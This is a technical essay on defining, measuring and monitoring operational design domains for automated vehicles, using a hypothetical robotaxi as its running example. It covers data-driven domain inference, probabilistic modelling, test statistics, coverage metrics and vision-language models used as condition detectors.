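*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. Each record is a point whose coordinates are values such as rainfall and speed. The simplest way to turn the points into a region is to take their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around them. But if a company's taxi had driven only at noon and at midnight, the hull of its records would also include the light levels of dusk.

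Their method, from the German Aerospace Center, follows the points more closely:

1. Engineers separate the records that belong to the ODD from any that they know lie outside it. They set aside some of the inside records for the last step.
2. A program merges records that are too close together for the instruments to distinguish, so that a thousand copies of one dry afternoon do not distort the result.
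3. The program puts a bump over each remaining record. The bump has height 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. Its width depends on the typical gap between neighbouring records, and isolated records get narrower bumps.
4. The program combines the bumps into one score, the "affinity". If a record from outside the ODD scores too high, the program shrinks the bump that contributes most, and repeats this until every such record scores low enough.
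5. The program uses the records set aside earlier to choose a threshold. Conditions that score at or above it are inside the ODD.

For a condition $x$ with attributes $x_k$, the bump over record $i$ and the combined affinity are

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\Big), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma_{ik}$ is the width of the bump along attribute $k$. Suppose rainfall is the only attribute, the taxi has driven in 2, 3 and 4 mm/h, and every bump has a width of 1 mm/h. At 5 mm/h the three bumps have heights of about 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, which combine to 0.66. At 7 mm/h the affinity is only about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes 5 mm/h and excludes 7.

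Affinity measures how close a condition is to the records. It is not a probability, so an affinity of 0.66 does not mean that the taxi has a 66% chance of driving safely.

The last step does involve a probability. Suppose the engineers are willing to wrongly exclude 10% of the conditions that belong in the ODD, and have set aside 999 records. They sort these by affinity and use the 100th lowest as the threshold. A future record drawn from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. The method gives no matching guarantee about conditions that the ODD wrongly includes.

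Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and checked each result against a million further points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the 10% threshold, it found only 59% of the points in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal ODD, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either.

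In another test, they removed a region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach, so a mistake could be fatal. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points in this region, compared with 4.2% for the new method. Giving the program examples from the region to exclude reduced this to 0.55%, but someone had to know about the region to supply them.

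The method may be harder to use for cars, because a road ODD has many attributes. In an artificial test with five attributes and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With a threshold chosen from the records set aside, it accepted at most 7% of outside points in every test. Christensen and colleagues also proved that the inferred region approaches the true one as records accumulate, but the proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the true region. A taxi fleet's records will not be, because the fleet will collect far more of them in dry weather than in heavy rain.

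### Finding the domain of a black box

A company may buy or train a driving feature without being able to explain why it works in one place and fails in another. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, look for the conditions in which such a feature meets its requirements, and keep updating them after deployment. They judge the feature's behaviour with fuzzy oracles, which are test procedures that can give a degree of success instead of a pass or a fail. For example, a lane change that leaves a slightly short gap might score 0.7. Engineers generate the results semi-automatically as conditional statements that people can read.

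In a case study on a lane-change assistant, Salvi and colleagues report a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed them to deploy the feature in a broader ODD. This is useful to a company that has set its limits too narrowly. But a broader ODD is not evidence of safer driving, and updating the ODD on the road requires some vehicle to encounter the new condition first. An earlier paper from the same group, *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (2022), divides an ODD into small fragments so a vehicle can adapt its driving smoothly as conditions change.

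In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid question whether human categories describe the right boundary. People describe an ODD in terms of fog, rain and road types, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers. They give the example of street art that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. A more serious example is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where the automated system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path each time. A list that included pedestrians, bicycles and darkness would not have revealed this problem.

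Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers write an ODD in the usual way, train the network, and then probe it to find the domain it has in effect learned. Differences between the written and learned domains would show where the network needs a monitor or another safeguard. They would retrain the network only if a difference is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it, because retraining can move the boundary again and invalidate part of the safety work.

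The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is still only an idea. Engineers would have to translate the network's internal patterns into something they can recognise on a street, and decide whether a momentary lapse matters. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Even so, their argument is a good reason to test conditions that people find easy as well as those they find hard.

### What a probability distribution adds

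With an ODD written as a set $D$, a tester can check whether a given failure happened inside the domain and look for parts of $D$ that have no tests. But if the taxi fails 50 of 10,000 tests, the tester cannot predict from $D$ how often it will fail in service, because the tests may have included far more or far less rain than the city gets.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but their samples were unrepresentative.

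Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology". It divides the ODD into classes, such as "night, heavy rain, pedestrian crossing", and gives each class the probability of meeting it. If class $c$ has probability $P(c)$ and the system fails in a share $f_c$ of tests in that class, the expected failure rate in service is

$$F = \sum_c P(c)\, f_c.$$

A tester can apply this formula to old test results by keeping the measured $f_c$ and replacing the proportions in the test set with $P(c)$. This requires tests in every class that occurs with appreciable frequency, and the tester has to recalculate the statistical significance. Wiesbrock also suggests dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each one, though he admits that this is hardly possible systematically.

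The probabilities are also hard to obtain, because ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million combinations. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the frequency of each value and simple descriptions of how attributes depend on one another, such as "snow only when it is cold". An algorithm then calculates the joint probabilities. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, depending on how rain and darkness are related.

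So far, Wiesbrock has worked this out for trains. A research project used his rough model of tracks, signals, weather and level crossings to generate simulated tests. He reports that in earlier experiments even a rough statistical model did much better than choosing test combinations without considering how often they occur. City streets have many more kinds of road users, whose behaviour may be harder to model.

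A probability distribution cannot replace the yes-or-no boundary. The taxi has to accept or decline each booking, and a 0.3% probability of snow is not enough to decide which. The distribution also depends more on the place than on the vehicle. The same taxi with the same ODD will meet heavy rain more often in Bergen than in Madrid, so the company needs one $D$ and a separate $P$ for each city.

An average over the distribution can also be unfair. In Wiesbrock's example, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, and the system appears to meet the requirement. Wiesbrock proposes calculating the distribution separately for each group and requiring the system to meet the limit in all of them. The taxi company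 could do the same for wheelchair users, or for everyone its taxis encounter in heavy rain.

### How many clean encounters a limit needs

Requirements for particular groups or conditions soon run into a shortage of data. Suppose the taxi meets $n$ pedestrians in heavy rain and handles every encounter correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

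$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. After 300 clean encounters, the company can say only that the failure rate in heavy rain is probably below 1%. If the fleet meets 100 pedestrians on a rainy day, a 1% rate would mean an average of one failure per rainy day. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean encounters in heavy rain. If 2% of all its encounters happen in heavy rain, it will need 1.5 million encounters overall. Wiesbrock's limit of one in 100 million would require 300 million clean tests for each group.

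Too few tests in heavy rain also limit what the company can claim about its service as a whole. After 300 encounters in heavy rain without a failure, the failure rate there could still be 1%. Since heavy rain accounts for 2% of encounters, it could add 2 failures per 10,000 encounters to the overall rate. At that rate, a company aiming for 1 in 10,000 overall would miss its target even if the taxi were perfect in dry weather. Heavy rain should therefore make up more than 2% of the company's test encounters, and the company should then weight the results by how often heavy rain occurs in service.

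Even 30,000 encounters will often not be enough. If the taxi's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for designing a test that tolerates some failures. With a 5% chance of rejecting this taxi and a 5% chance of accepting one that fails at 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 315,000 encounters.

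All these figures assume that the encounters are independent, represent what the taxi will meet, and involve the same system. Three hundred pedestrians on one street during one storm provide much weaker evidence than 300 spread over a year. If the company retrains the perception network halfway through, it cannot simply add the old encounters to the new ones. Simulation can supply enough encounters, and Wiesbrock recommends it because labelled test data is expensive. But 30,000 simulated encounters only show how the taxi performs in simulated rain. If the simulator leaves out the spray from a passing lorry, more runs will not reveal any problems the spray causes.

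### Whether past driving can define the domain

The main objection to inferring an ODD from data is that SAE defines an ODD by what engineers designed a system to do, while records show where it has worked. A company can easily answer this definitional objection by adopting the inferred region as its ODD and taking responsibility for it. The more serious problem is that the inferred region may be wrong.

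The taxi may have been lucky in some conditions where it doesn't drive safely enough, and there will be others it could handle safely enough that nobody has tried. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves unsafe conditions inside the ODD if they appear among the accepted records, and excludes good conditions that do not appear. They regard the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and leave the question of safety to separate work.

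The records also depend on earlier decisions. If the operator withdraws its taxis whenever rain exceeds 10 mm/h, the records will include no heavier rain, and an ODD inferred from them will end near 10 mm/h. That limit will only repeat the operator's rule, even though it looks like a measurement. The first step of the method has a similar weakness, since someone must already have decided which records belong to the ODD.

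The objection is weaker against methods that measure performance, such as the risk-based patent, decision trees and Salvi and colleagues' oracles. These methods estimate $S$ directly and can use simulation to include conditions in which no taxi has driven. The result depends on how engineers define success. If they count every drive without a collision as safe, a taxi that passes cyclists with 30 cm to spare will get an overly broad ODD.

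### Combining measured and reasoned limits

When engineers understand how a failure happens, they should generally work out the form of the limit by reasoning and use data to fill in the numbers. The stopping-distance formula shows how speed and rain interact, so engineers don't have to learn this from crashes. The company only has to measure braking and detection range in the rain. It can do much of this on a test track, using dummies in dark coats, instead of waiting for accidents. At 40 m, 300 successful detections in a row would support a failure rate below 1% at that distance, though that may still be too high.

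Data should have a larger role when nobody understands the failure, as with many perception errors. It is also useful for an older system whose designers left no adequate description. Christensen and colleagues recommend their method for areas with little expert knowledge, and want it to support experts in other areas. An inferred region can give hazard analysts a first draft, and a cluster of failures on wet roads at sunset can help them find a cause missing from their fault tree.

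If the company has both a reasoned region $D_r$ and a measured one $D_m$, the cautious choice for the first release is their overlap, $D_r \cap D_m$. If the analysis permits a condition but the taxi performs badly in it, the company should exclude the condition and find out what the analysis missed. If the taxi performs well in a condition that the analysis excludes, the company should first check how much evidence it has. For example, the analysis might exclude tramlines because wet rails are slippery, while taxis on diversions have crossed them 500 times without trouble. If the rails were dry every time, the crossings support a failure rate below 0.6% on dry rails but give no reason to allow the taxi onto wet ones.

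## Measuring size, coverage and completeness

An engineer might notice only by chance that all 500 tram crossings were on dry rails. To find such gaps systematically, the company has to measure coverage, which is how much of its ODD it has examined. People often confuse coverage with size, which is how large the ODD is, and completeness, which is whether its description includes everything that matters. A small ODD can be thoroughly tested and still be incompletely described. For example, a shuttle's ODD might be a single road in daylight, and its engineers might have tested every metre of it, but the description may not mention the geese that cross the road each spring.

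### How large the domain is

*Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) treats an ODD as a set, much as Shakeri does, and measures it against the full range of conditions. Its example has three road types (highway, country road and city street) and lane widths from 2 to 4 m. The ODD allows highways and country roads, with lanes at least 2.5 m wide. It includes two of the three road types, or 66.7%, and (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2) = 75% of the range of lane widths.

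A carmaker probably cares more about how much of the road network its customers can use. If highways make up 25% of all road kilometres, country roads 40% and city streets 35%, an ODD with only highways and country roads covers 25 + 40 = 65% of the network. This is close to 66.7%, the share of road types included, only by chance. If city streets made up 80% of the network, the same ODD would still include two-thirds of the road types but only 20% of the road kilometres.

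To get one number for several attributes, Kaiser and colleagues suggest a weighted sum,

$$m = \sum_i w_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the share for attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is its importance to the user. A system that can handle 75% of roads by lane width and 50% by road type, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, scores 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. This does not mean that it can drive on 70% of roads. Road type alone rules out half of them, so the true share is between 25% and 50%, depending on how many roads fail both tests. The score is useful for ranking products by a customer's preferences, but it would be misleading in a safety case.

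To compare two ODDs, $A$ and $B$, they use the Jaccard index, which divides what the two have in common by everything that either contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two taxis differ only in their rain limits, 10 and 20 mm/h, the index is 10/20 = 0.5. For a highway-only system and a city-only system, the index for the whole ODDs is 0, because no road is both a highway and a city street. Kaiser and colleagues say that these two systems still overlap if they accept the same lane widths, but this is true only of the lane widths. It therefore usually makes more sense to compare ODDs one attribute at a time, which they also recommend for many practical cases.

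These sizes depend on where the scale ends. A rain limit of 10 mm/h covers 10% of a scale that stops at 100 mm/h and 5% of one that stops at 200 mm/h, although the taxi can drive on the same days in both cases.

An ODD can also be large but of little use. Kaiser and colleagues used map data to analyse how a motorway driving system would handle a trip from Aachen via Berlin to a town near Munich. If the system could handle everything on a motorway with separated carriageways, 1,206 km of the trip would be inside its ODD, and the driver would have to take over twice. If it could not merge where a lane ends, the distance inside the ODD would fall by only 7%, to 1,117 km, but the driver would have to take over 258 times. The longest uninterrupted stretch would shrink from 5.7 hours to about ten minutes.

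### A list that stays open

Before a company can measure coverage, it needs a list of what to cover. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that this list is much longer than official guidance suggests and that nobody can finish it. They start from NHTSA's 2017 guidance, whose list of factors ends with "other domain constraints". They have found on autonomous vehicle projects that this category can be extensive and that filling it in takes considerable experience.

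Their own list for the ODD includes road camber, air density, blue stop signs, local customs for negotiating right of way, and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. Three more lists cover the objects and events a vehicle must respond to (a bouncing drink can, a funeral procession), the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations (smashed insects on a sensor).

A vehicle can meet any combination of entries from the four lists. For example, the taxi might have to turn left across a funeral procession, in fog, with a dirty sensor. Koopman and Fratrik want the company either to show that the taxi handles each combination or to declare that combination outside the intended operation. They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because a large fleet meets unlikely situations often. If something happens once in 100,000 trips, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips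 a day will meet it every other day on average.

The paper describes its lists as "almost certainly incomplete". A 2019 blog post, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, reproduced the ODD list with a request for missing items, and a reader suggested opportunities for malicious exploitation. The full paper mentions attacks, but under faults, so a team that used only the ODD list could have overlooked them.

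Koopman and Fratrik base this argument on professional experience and give no figures for how often a missing factor has caused a failure. They aim only to stop companies from being surprised by factors that somebody in the industry already knew about.

### Counting the combinations

Even a short list produces more combinations than anyone can test. Suppose the taxi company settles on twelve attributes and divides each into four values, such as no rain, light rain, moderate rain and heavy rain up to its limit. The number of combinations is

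$$4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

At one simulated test per second, it would take 194 days to run through them once.

A common way to reduce this number is to require only that every pair of values from two different attributes appears together in at least one test. Twelve attributes form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs of values to cover. Each test gives every attribute a value, so it covers 66 of them.

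The company needs at least 16 tests, because any two attributes have 16 pairs of values and each test can cover only one of those pairs. The mathematician Colbourn gives the general lower bound as $v^t$ tests to cover every combination of values for any $t$ attributes with $v$ values each.

In this case 16 tests are not enough. Each test covers 66 pairs of values, so 16 tests could cover all 1,056 pairs only if no pair appeared twice, which means any two tests could agree on at most one attribute. Each attribute would split the tests into four groups of four that share a value, giving 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of tests that agree on that attribute. Sixteen tests form only 120 pairs, so they could cover at most 120/24 = 5 attributes this way, and the company has twelve. The smallest sufficient number is generally unknown for problems of this kind, according to NIST, the US standards institute, but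 software can find reasonably small sets of tests.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied this idea to driving conditions. They also built a prototype that proposes test images for a camera system that detects the car ahead. Twenty conditions with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values.

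Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Recall the pedestrian in a dark coat whom the taxi failed to recognise on a wet road at night. These four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Light | Pedestrian's coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Light |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dark |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Dark |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Light |

The taxi could pass all four and still hit the pedestrian, because no test combines a wet road, night and a dark coat.

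With twelve attributes there are 220 × 64 = 14,080 such triples, and covering them all requires at least 64 tests. A set of 30 tests that covered every pair would cover at most 30 × 220 = 6,600 triples, or 47%.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device cases. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure required more than six. NIST therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions, which it considers close to exhaustive testing. For the taxi, this would take at least 256 tests for combinations of four and 4,096 for combinations of six, which a simulator could easily run.

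However, this evidence comes from ordinary software, which usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur. A perception network may miss one pedestrian in a hundred under the same listed conditions because of a pose or reflection that the list omits. A single test of each combination would probably not reveal this. By the earlier calculation, the company would need about 300 encounters without a miss in a given combination to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

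The combinations also leave out changes over time. Kaiser and colleagues point out that a drive in sunshine and another in rain do not replace a drive during which it starts to rain, because dangerous reactions often result from such transitions.

### Weighting the conditions

A plain percentage counts every combination equally, including those that cannot occur. If the taxi's attributes include light and glare, the full list will include low sun at midnight. This impossible pair appears in $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations, a sixteenth of the total, so the company could never cover more than 93.75% of the list.

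Cheng and colleagues let engineers write rules that remove such combinations from the count. This is sensible, but it gives the company an easy way to improve its score. For example, an engineer might rule out heavy rain on a dry road, forgetting that the road stays dry under a railway bridge, where the taxi suddenly gains grip and then loses it. A reviewer should therefore ask for the reason behind each exclusion.

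The remaining combinations differ in how common they are and how much harm they could cause. Weighted coverage takes this into account:

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{tested}} w_c}{\sum_{c \in D} w_c},$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of combination $c$. Suppose an ODD has 100 possible combinations and the company has tested 90 of them, so its unweighted coverage is 90%. If the other ten make up ordinary evening traffic and account for 40% of all driving, coverage weighted by exposure is only 60%. If they instead consist of heavy rain at night, they might account for 1% of driving and half of all expected deaths. Coverage would then be 99% by exposure but 50% by expected harm.

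Exposure data therefore help the company find gaps in common conditions, but they can hide gaps in rare, deadly ones. Weighting by harm avoids this, but expected harm depends partly on how often the taxi fails, which nobody knows for untested conditions. The company would have to assume a failure rate for those, preferably a pessimistic one. In Cheng and colleagues' method, experts set the weights directly. If they give both rain and night a weight of 3, the method requires 3 × 3 = 9 data points for rain at night.

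Exposure also depends on how conditions are correlated, which probability distributions like Wiesbrock's are meant to capture. In an example from Kaiser and colleagues, highway driving at night could be half as common as an estimate made by multiplying the separate shares for highways and night, because people may avoid highways after dark. For the taxi, such an estimate might instead be too low, since people are more likely to call a taxi when it rains.

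Averages create another problem, which real traffic data illustrate. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, count how often each tag (a label such as "truck" or "vehicle braking") occurs in each category of scenario. Suppose there are $M$ pairings of a tag with a category, the data contain $N_p$ scenarios for pairing $p$, and the engineers want $n$ examples of each. Then

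$$\text{coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{p=1}^{M} \min\left(1, \frac{N_p}{n}\right).$$

The minimum stops thousands of easy examples from making up for a missing one.

They applied the formula to more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories. Coverage was 100% for $n = 10$. Calculated from their published counts, coverage for $n = 20$ is still 99.4%, although four of the 180 pairings have too few examples. In all four, the vehicle is changing lanes close to other traffic, which is one of the harder manoeuvres on a motorway. A list of the weakest pairings would be more useful to a tester than the average. The tags also describe only the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles, so the 100% does not account for rain, darkness or roadworks.

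### Whether full coverage shows completeness

If the company has a permitted range and tests for every attribute in the ISO taxonomy, it might claim that its ODD is complete.

ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* treats completeness as relative to a list of attributes, because nobody can specify everything in advance on open roads. It accepts that no such list can be exhaustive, but requires each ODD to settle the status of every attribute on the list it uses. The best argument for accepting this kind of completeness claim is that an inspector can check it. Two companies that use the same list have to answer the same questions, so if fog is on the list, neither can omit it unnoticed. A regulator also needs a point at which it can approve a vehicle, and would never reach one if an ODD had to cover everything.

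Kaiser and colleagues offer a formula for this. If $P$ contains the conditions that an ODD explicitly permits, $F$ those it explicitly forbids, and $O$ all the conditions in the reference list, then

$$\text{specification completeness} = \frac{|P \cup F|}{|O|}.$$

A simpler version counts the attributes an ODD covers. The taxi's table in an earlier section covers six, so it would score 50% against a list of twelve. ASAM's approach is more lenient, because a general rule that forbids (or permits) everything unmentioned helps make the ODD complete. Counting attributes seems better for an audit, because it shows which ones the author may never have considered.

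The argument against the claim is that a score of 100% cannot reveal a factor missing from the list. *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, gives examples. Cobblestones behave differently from smooth concrete, a new style of clothing may cause perception errors, and a group of 20 people running in formation near a military base may cause errors in the software that predicts pedestrian movement. A company could test every entry in a taxonomy that has "pedestrian" but no "formation runners" and never encounter the problem.

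A coarse list also makes high coverage easier to reach. If the taxi company divided its twelve attributes into two values each instead of four, it would have 4,096 combinations to test instead of 16.8 million. If it had tested all 16.8 million and then discovered a thirteenth attribute with four values, its coverage would drop from 100% to at most 25%, even though it would understand the environment better. A regulator that rewarded high coverage would discourage companies from looking for new attributes.

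De Gelder and colleagues encountered a mild version of this. Their ten categories covered about 75% of the moments in the motorway data. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%. Replacing all the categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also achieve 100%, but would give a tester almost no information.

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) treats coverage as a quantity and completeness as a yes-or-no judgment about whether a set of scenario categories captures every relevant situation well enough for a given use. To support a judgment of completeness, engineers hypothesize that something is missing, such as a kind of interaction between road users, and look for evidence that it is. They must define each category by what it contains, because a catch-all such as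 "not a vehicle" could include things that nobody has thought about.

Glasmacher and colleagues tried this on recordings of 13,499 road users at four German intersections. Every second of the recordings fitted at least one category, and new categories became rarer as they added data. This supports completeness only for those intersections and for a simplified vehicle that reacts to the movement of others and has no perception problems. They acknowledge that the data are far from sufficient for a realistic ODD, and that new kinds of road user can make an old conclusion wrong.

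Full coverage of a good taxonomy is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, but the company needs other ways to find omissions. In *Defining operating scenarios*, Hawkins recommends comparing the specified scenarios with what vehicles encounter in the field. Koopman suggests on his blog investigating whether failures that look like faults in perception, planning or prediction come from a gap in the ODD. For example, if the taxi keeps skidding slightly on one street, the cause may be its brakes, or it may be cobblestones that were left out of the ODD.

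Such records can also give a rough estimate of what is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates the chance that the next event will be of a new type as the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If the fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 50 types have occurred only once, that chance is about 0.5%. At 20 unusual events a day, the company should expect a new type about every ten days. The estimate holds only for the streets and seasons in which the fleet already drives, and it omits any event that neither the software nor a person recognised as unusual.

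## Leaving the domain while driving

Even a complete ODD protects people only if the taxi stays inside it or leaves it safely. If snow starts while the taxi is crossing a bridge, a rule against driving in snow won't keep its tires from slipping. The company therefore has to keep the taxi off the bridge that day or make sure it can reach the other side and stop.

### Keeping the taxi inside

Gyllenhammar and colleagues link their four strategies for preventing an ODD exit to use cases, so that a company can deal with a whole group of operating conditions at once. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, draw on this work and on ISO 21448 for three measures: leaving unsuitable roads out of the network, blocking the ADS from engaging, and starting a safe fallback promptly. Waymo has also withdrawn vehicles from particular places at times of raised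 flood risk. The taxi company could use all of these:

- It removes roads that the taxi cannot handle from the map, so the taxi never plans a route along an 80 km/h road.
- Its software declines a booking if the forecast shows more than 10 mm/h of rain anywhere on the route.
- It closes certain places to its taxis at certain times. For example, it might close an underpass whenever a storm warning is in force, although the underpass stays dry in most storms.
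- The taxi monitors conditions as it drives, and responds before it crosses a limit.

Removing roads, declining bookings and closing underpasses all happen before the taxi meets the condition, when there is no time pressure, and they are easy to check. But forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, so the taxi will still need to monitor conditions itself.

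### From measurement to response

To monitor rain, the taxi has to estimate the rainfall, compare it with the limit, predict whether it will soon exceed the limit, and then act. The comparison is easy, and a solver like the one in VeriODD can do it. Most of the difficulty comes from delay and error in the other steps.

The averaging period in the written ODD also determines how late the taxi reacts to rain. Suppose the rain jumps from nothing to 60 mm/h, and the taxi's limit is 10 mm/h averaged over one minute. The average reaches the limit after ten seconds, when a taxi travelling at 50 km/h has driven about 140 m. With an hourly average, the taxi would continue for ten minutes and more than 8 km.

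When rain builds up gradually, the taxi can act in advance. Let $r$ be the measured rainfall, $e$ the largest likely error in the measurement, $\dot r$ the rate at which the rain is increasing, and $T$ the time the taxi needs to find a safe place and stop. It should start to pull over when

$$r + e + \dot r\,T \ge 10.$$

A taxi whose ODD allows rain of up to 10 mm/h may have to start pulling over when its sensor reads 5 mm/h. This happens if the rain is increasing by 2 mm/h every minute, the taxi needs 90 seconds to stop somewhere safe, and the sensor may read 2 mm/h too low. Many of the showers that trigger these stops would have peaked at 7 or 8 mm/h and done no harm, so the taxi company has a good reason to pay for a better rain sensor or find more places to stop.

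The mildest response is to slow down or choose another route. The taxi could also hand over to a person or, failing that, stop. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO 34503 requires a handover to a user who is ready to drive, or a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition, when the vehicle reaches the border of its ODD. SAE's J3016 allows an ADS to keep driving briefly after a sudden change, such as obscured lane lines, and does not necessarily count this as an exit. This is sensible when spray from a passing lorry hides the lines for a second, because an emergency stop would be more dangerous than driving on. The company still has to decide how long the ADS may continue in such conditions.

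### What a map can settle

Some attributes hardly change from day to day, such as road type, speed limit, tunnels and tramlines. The taxi can check these against a map before it leaves, provided the map is up to date. It has to detect others as it drives, such as spilled gravel, standing water and a police officer in the road.

Roadworks are only partly predictable. A highway authority usually plans them and can publish the dates, but the crew may start early or put the cones somewhere else. A company can use the schedule to learn of some closures the day before, but its vehicles still need perception to detect the ones the schedule misses.

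Late perception is dangerous at freeway speeds. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 105 km/h on a dry road and can see a lane closure from 120 m away. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it needs about 85 m to stop, which leaves 35 m to spare. If it recognises the closure two seconds late, it has already travelled 58 m and reaches the cones at about 61 km/h. If it never recognises the closure, it drives among the workers at full speed.

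Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm is also a hazard if it triggers an unnecessary fallback or disengagement in dense traffic. False alarms are hard to avoid when a forbidden condition is rare. Suppose the condition occurs on one road segment in 1,000, and a detector catches 92% of these segments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over 100,000 segments, it would give 92 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

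### Vision-language models as detectors

A taxonomy has hundreds of entries, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, might avoid this because an engineer could add a new attribute by describing it in words. Ünal and colleagues, from Volkswagen and several research institutions, tested the idea in a May 2026 paper.

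They collected 2,320 public images, ten for each of 232 concepts taken mostly from ISO's taxonomy. The concepts were 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 other conditions that can cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. They left out pedestrians and vehicles, for which good detectors already exist. Each image had only one correct label, even if it showed several things, so they could measure only recall, the share of images for which the model gave that label.

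GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With all the concepts in one flat list, recall was 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, raised it to 0.59, and requiring each expert to reason through set criteria before answering raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to identify the type of road first, and then only the concepts expected on such a road, reduced recall to 0.22, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later.

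With the best instructions, the four models in the comparison scored as follows:

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

A recall of 0.73 means the model missed 27 of every 100 conditions. A moving vehicle can check for the same condition many times. Three checks would reduce the misses to about 2% if the errors were independent, but that is unlikely, since a model that mistakes black ice for a wet road in one frame will probably do so in the next.

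The models did better on Mapillary Vistas, an existing set of street images with fewer and more familiar categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects there, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. A company that looked only at these results would overestimate how well the models detect unusual conditions.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models are not good enough to work alone as an onboard ODD sensor, but could help people audit a route beforehand. This seems right for the four models they tested, but all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Speed could remain a problem, because the best instructions took more than 24,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces) and required submitting every image five times. Most of the images also showed daytime scenes, but the taxi has to recognise a flooded street at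 night.

### A smaller domain for a damaged vehicle

A taxi can sometimes keep driving when something goes wrong. In 2018 Colwell and colleagues proposed the restricted operational domain, the part of the ODD in which a vehicle with reduced abilities can still drive safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes their example of a sensor failure that shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle switches to a degraded mode, in which it may still finish its trip.

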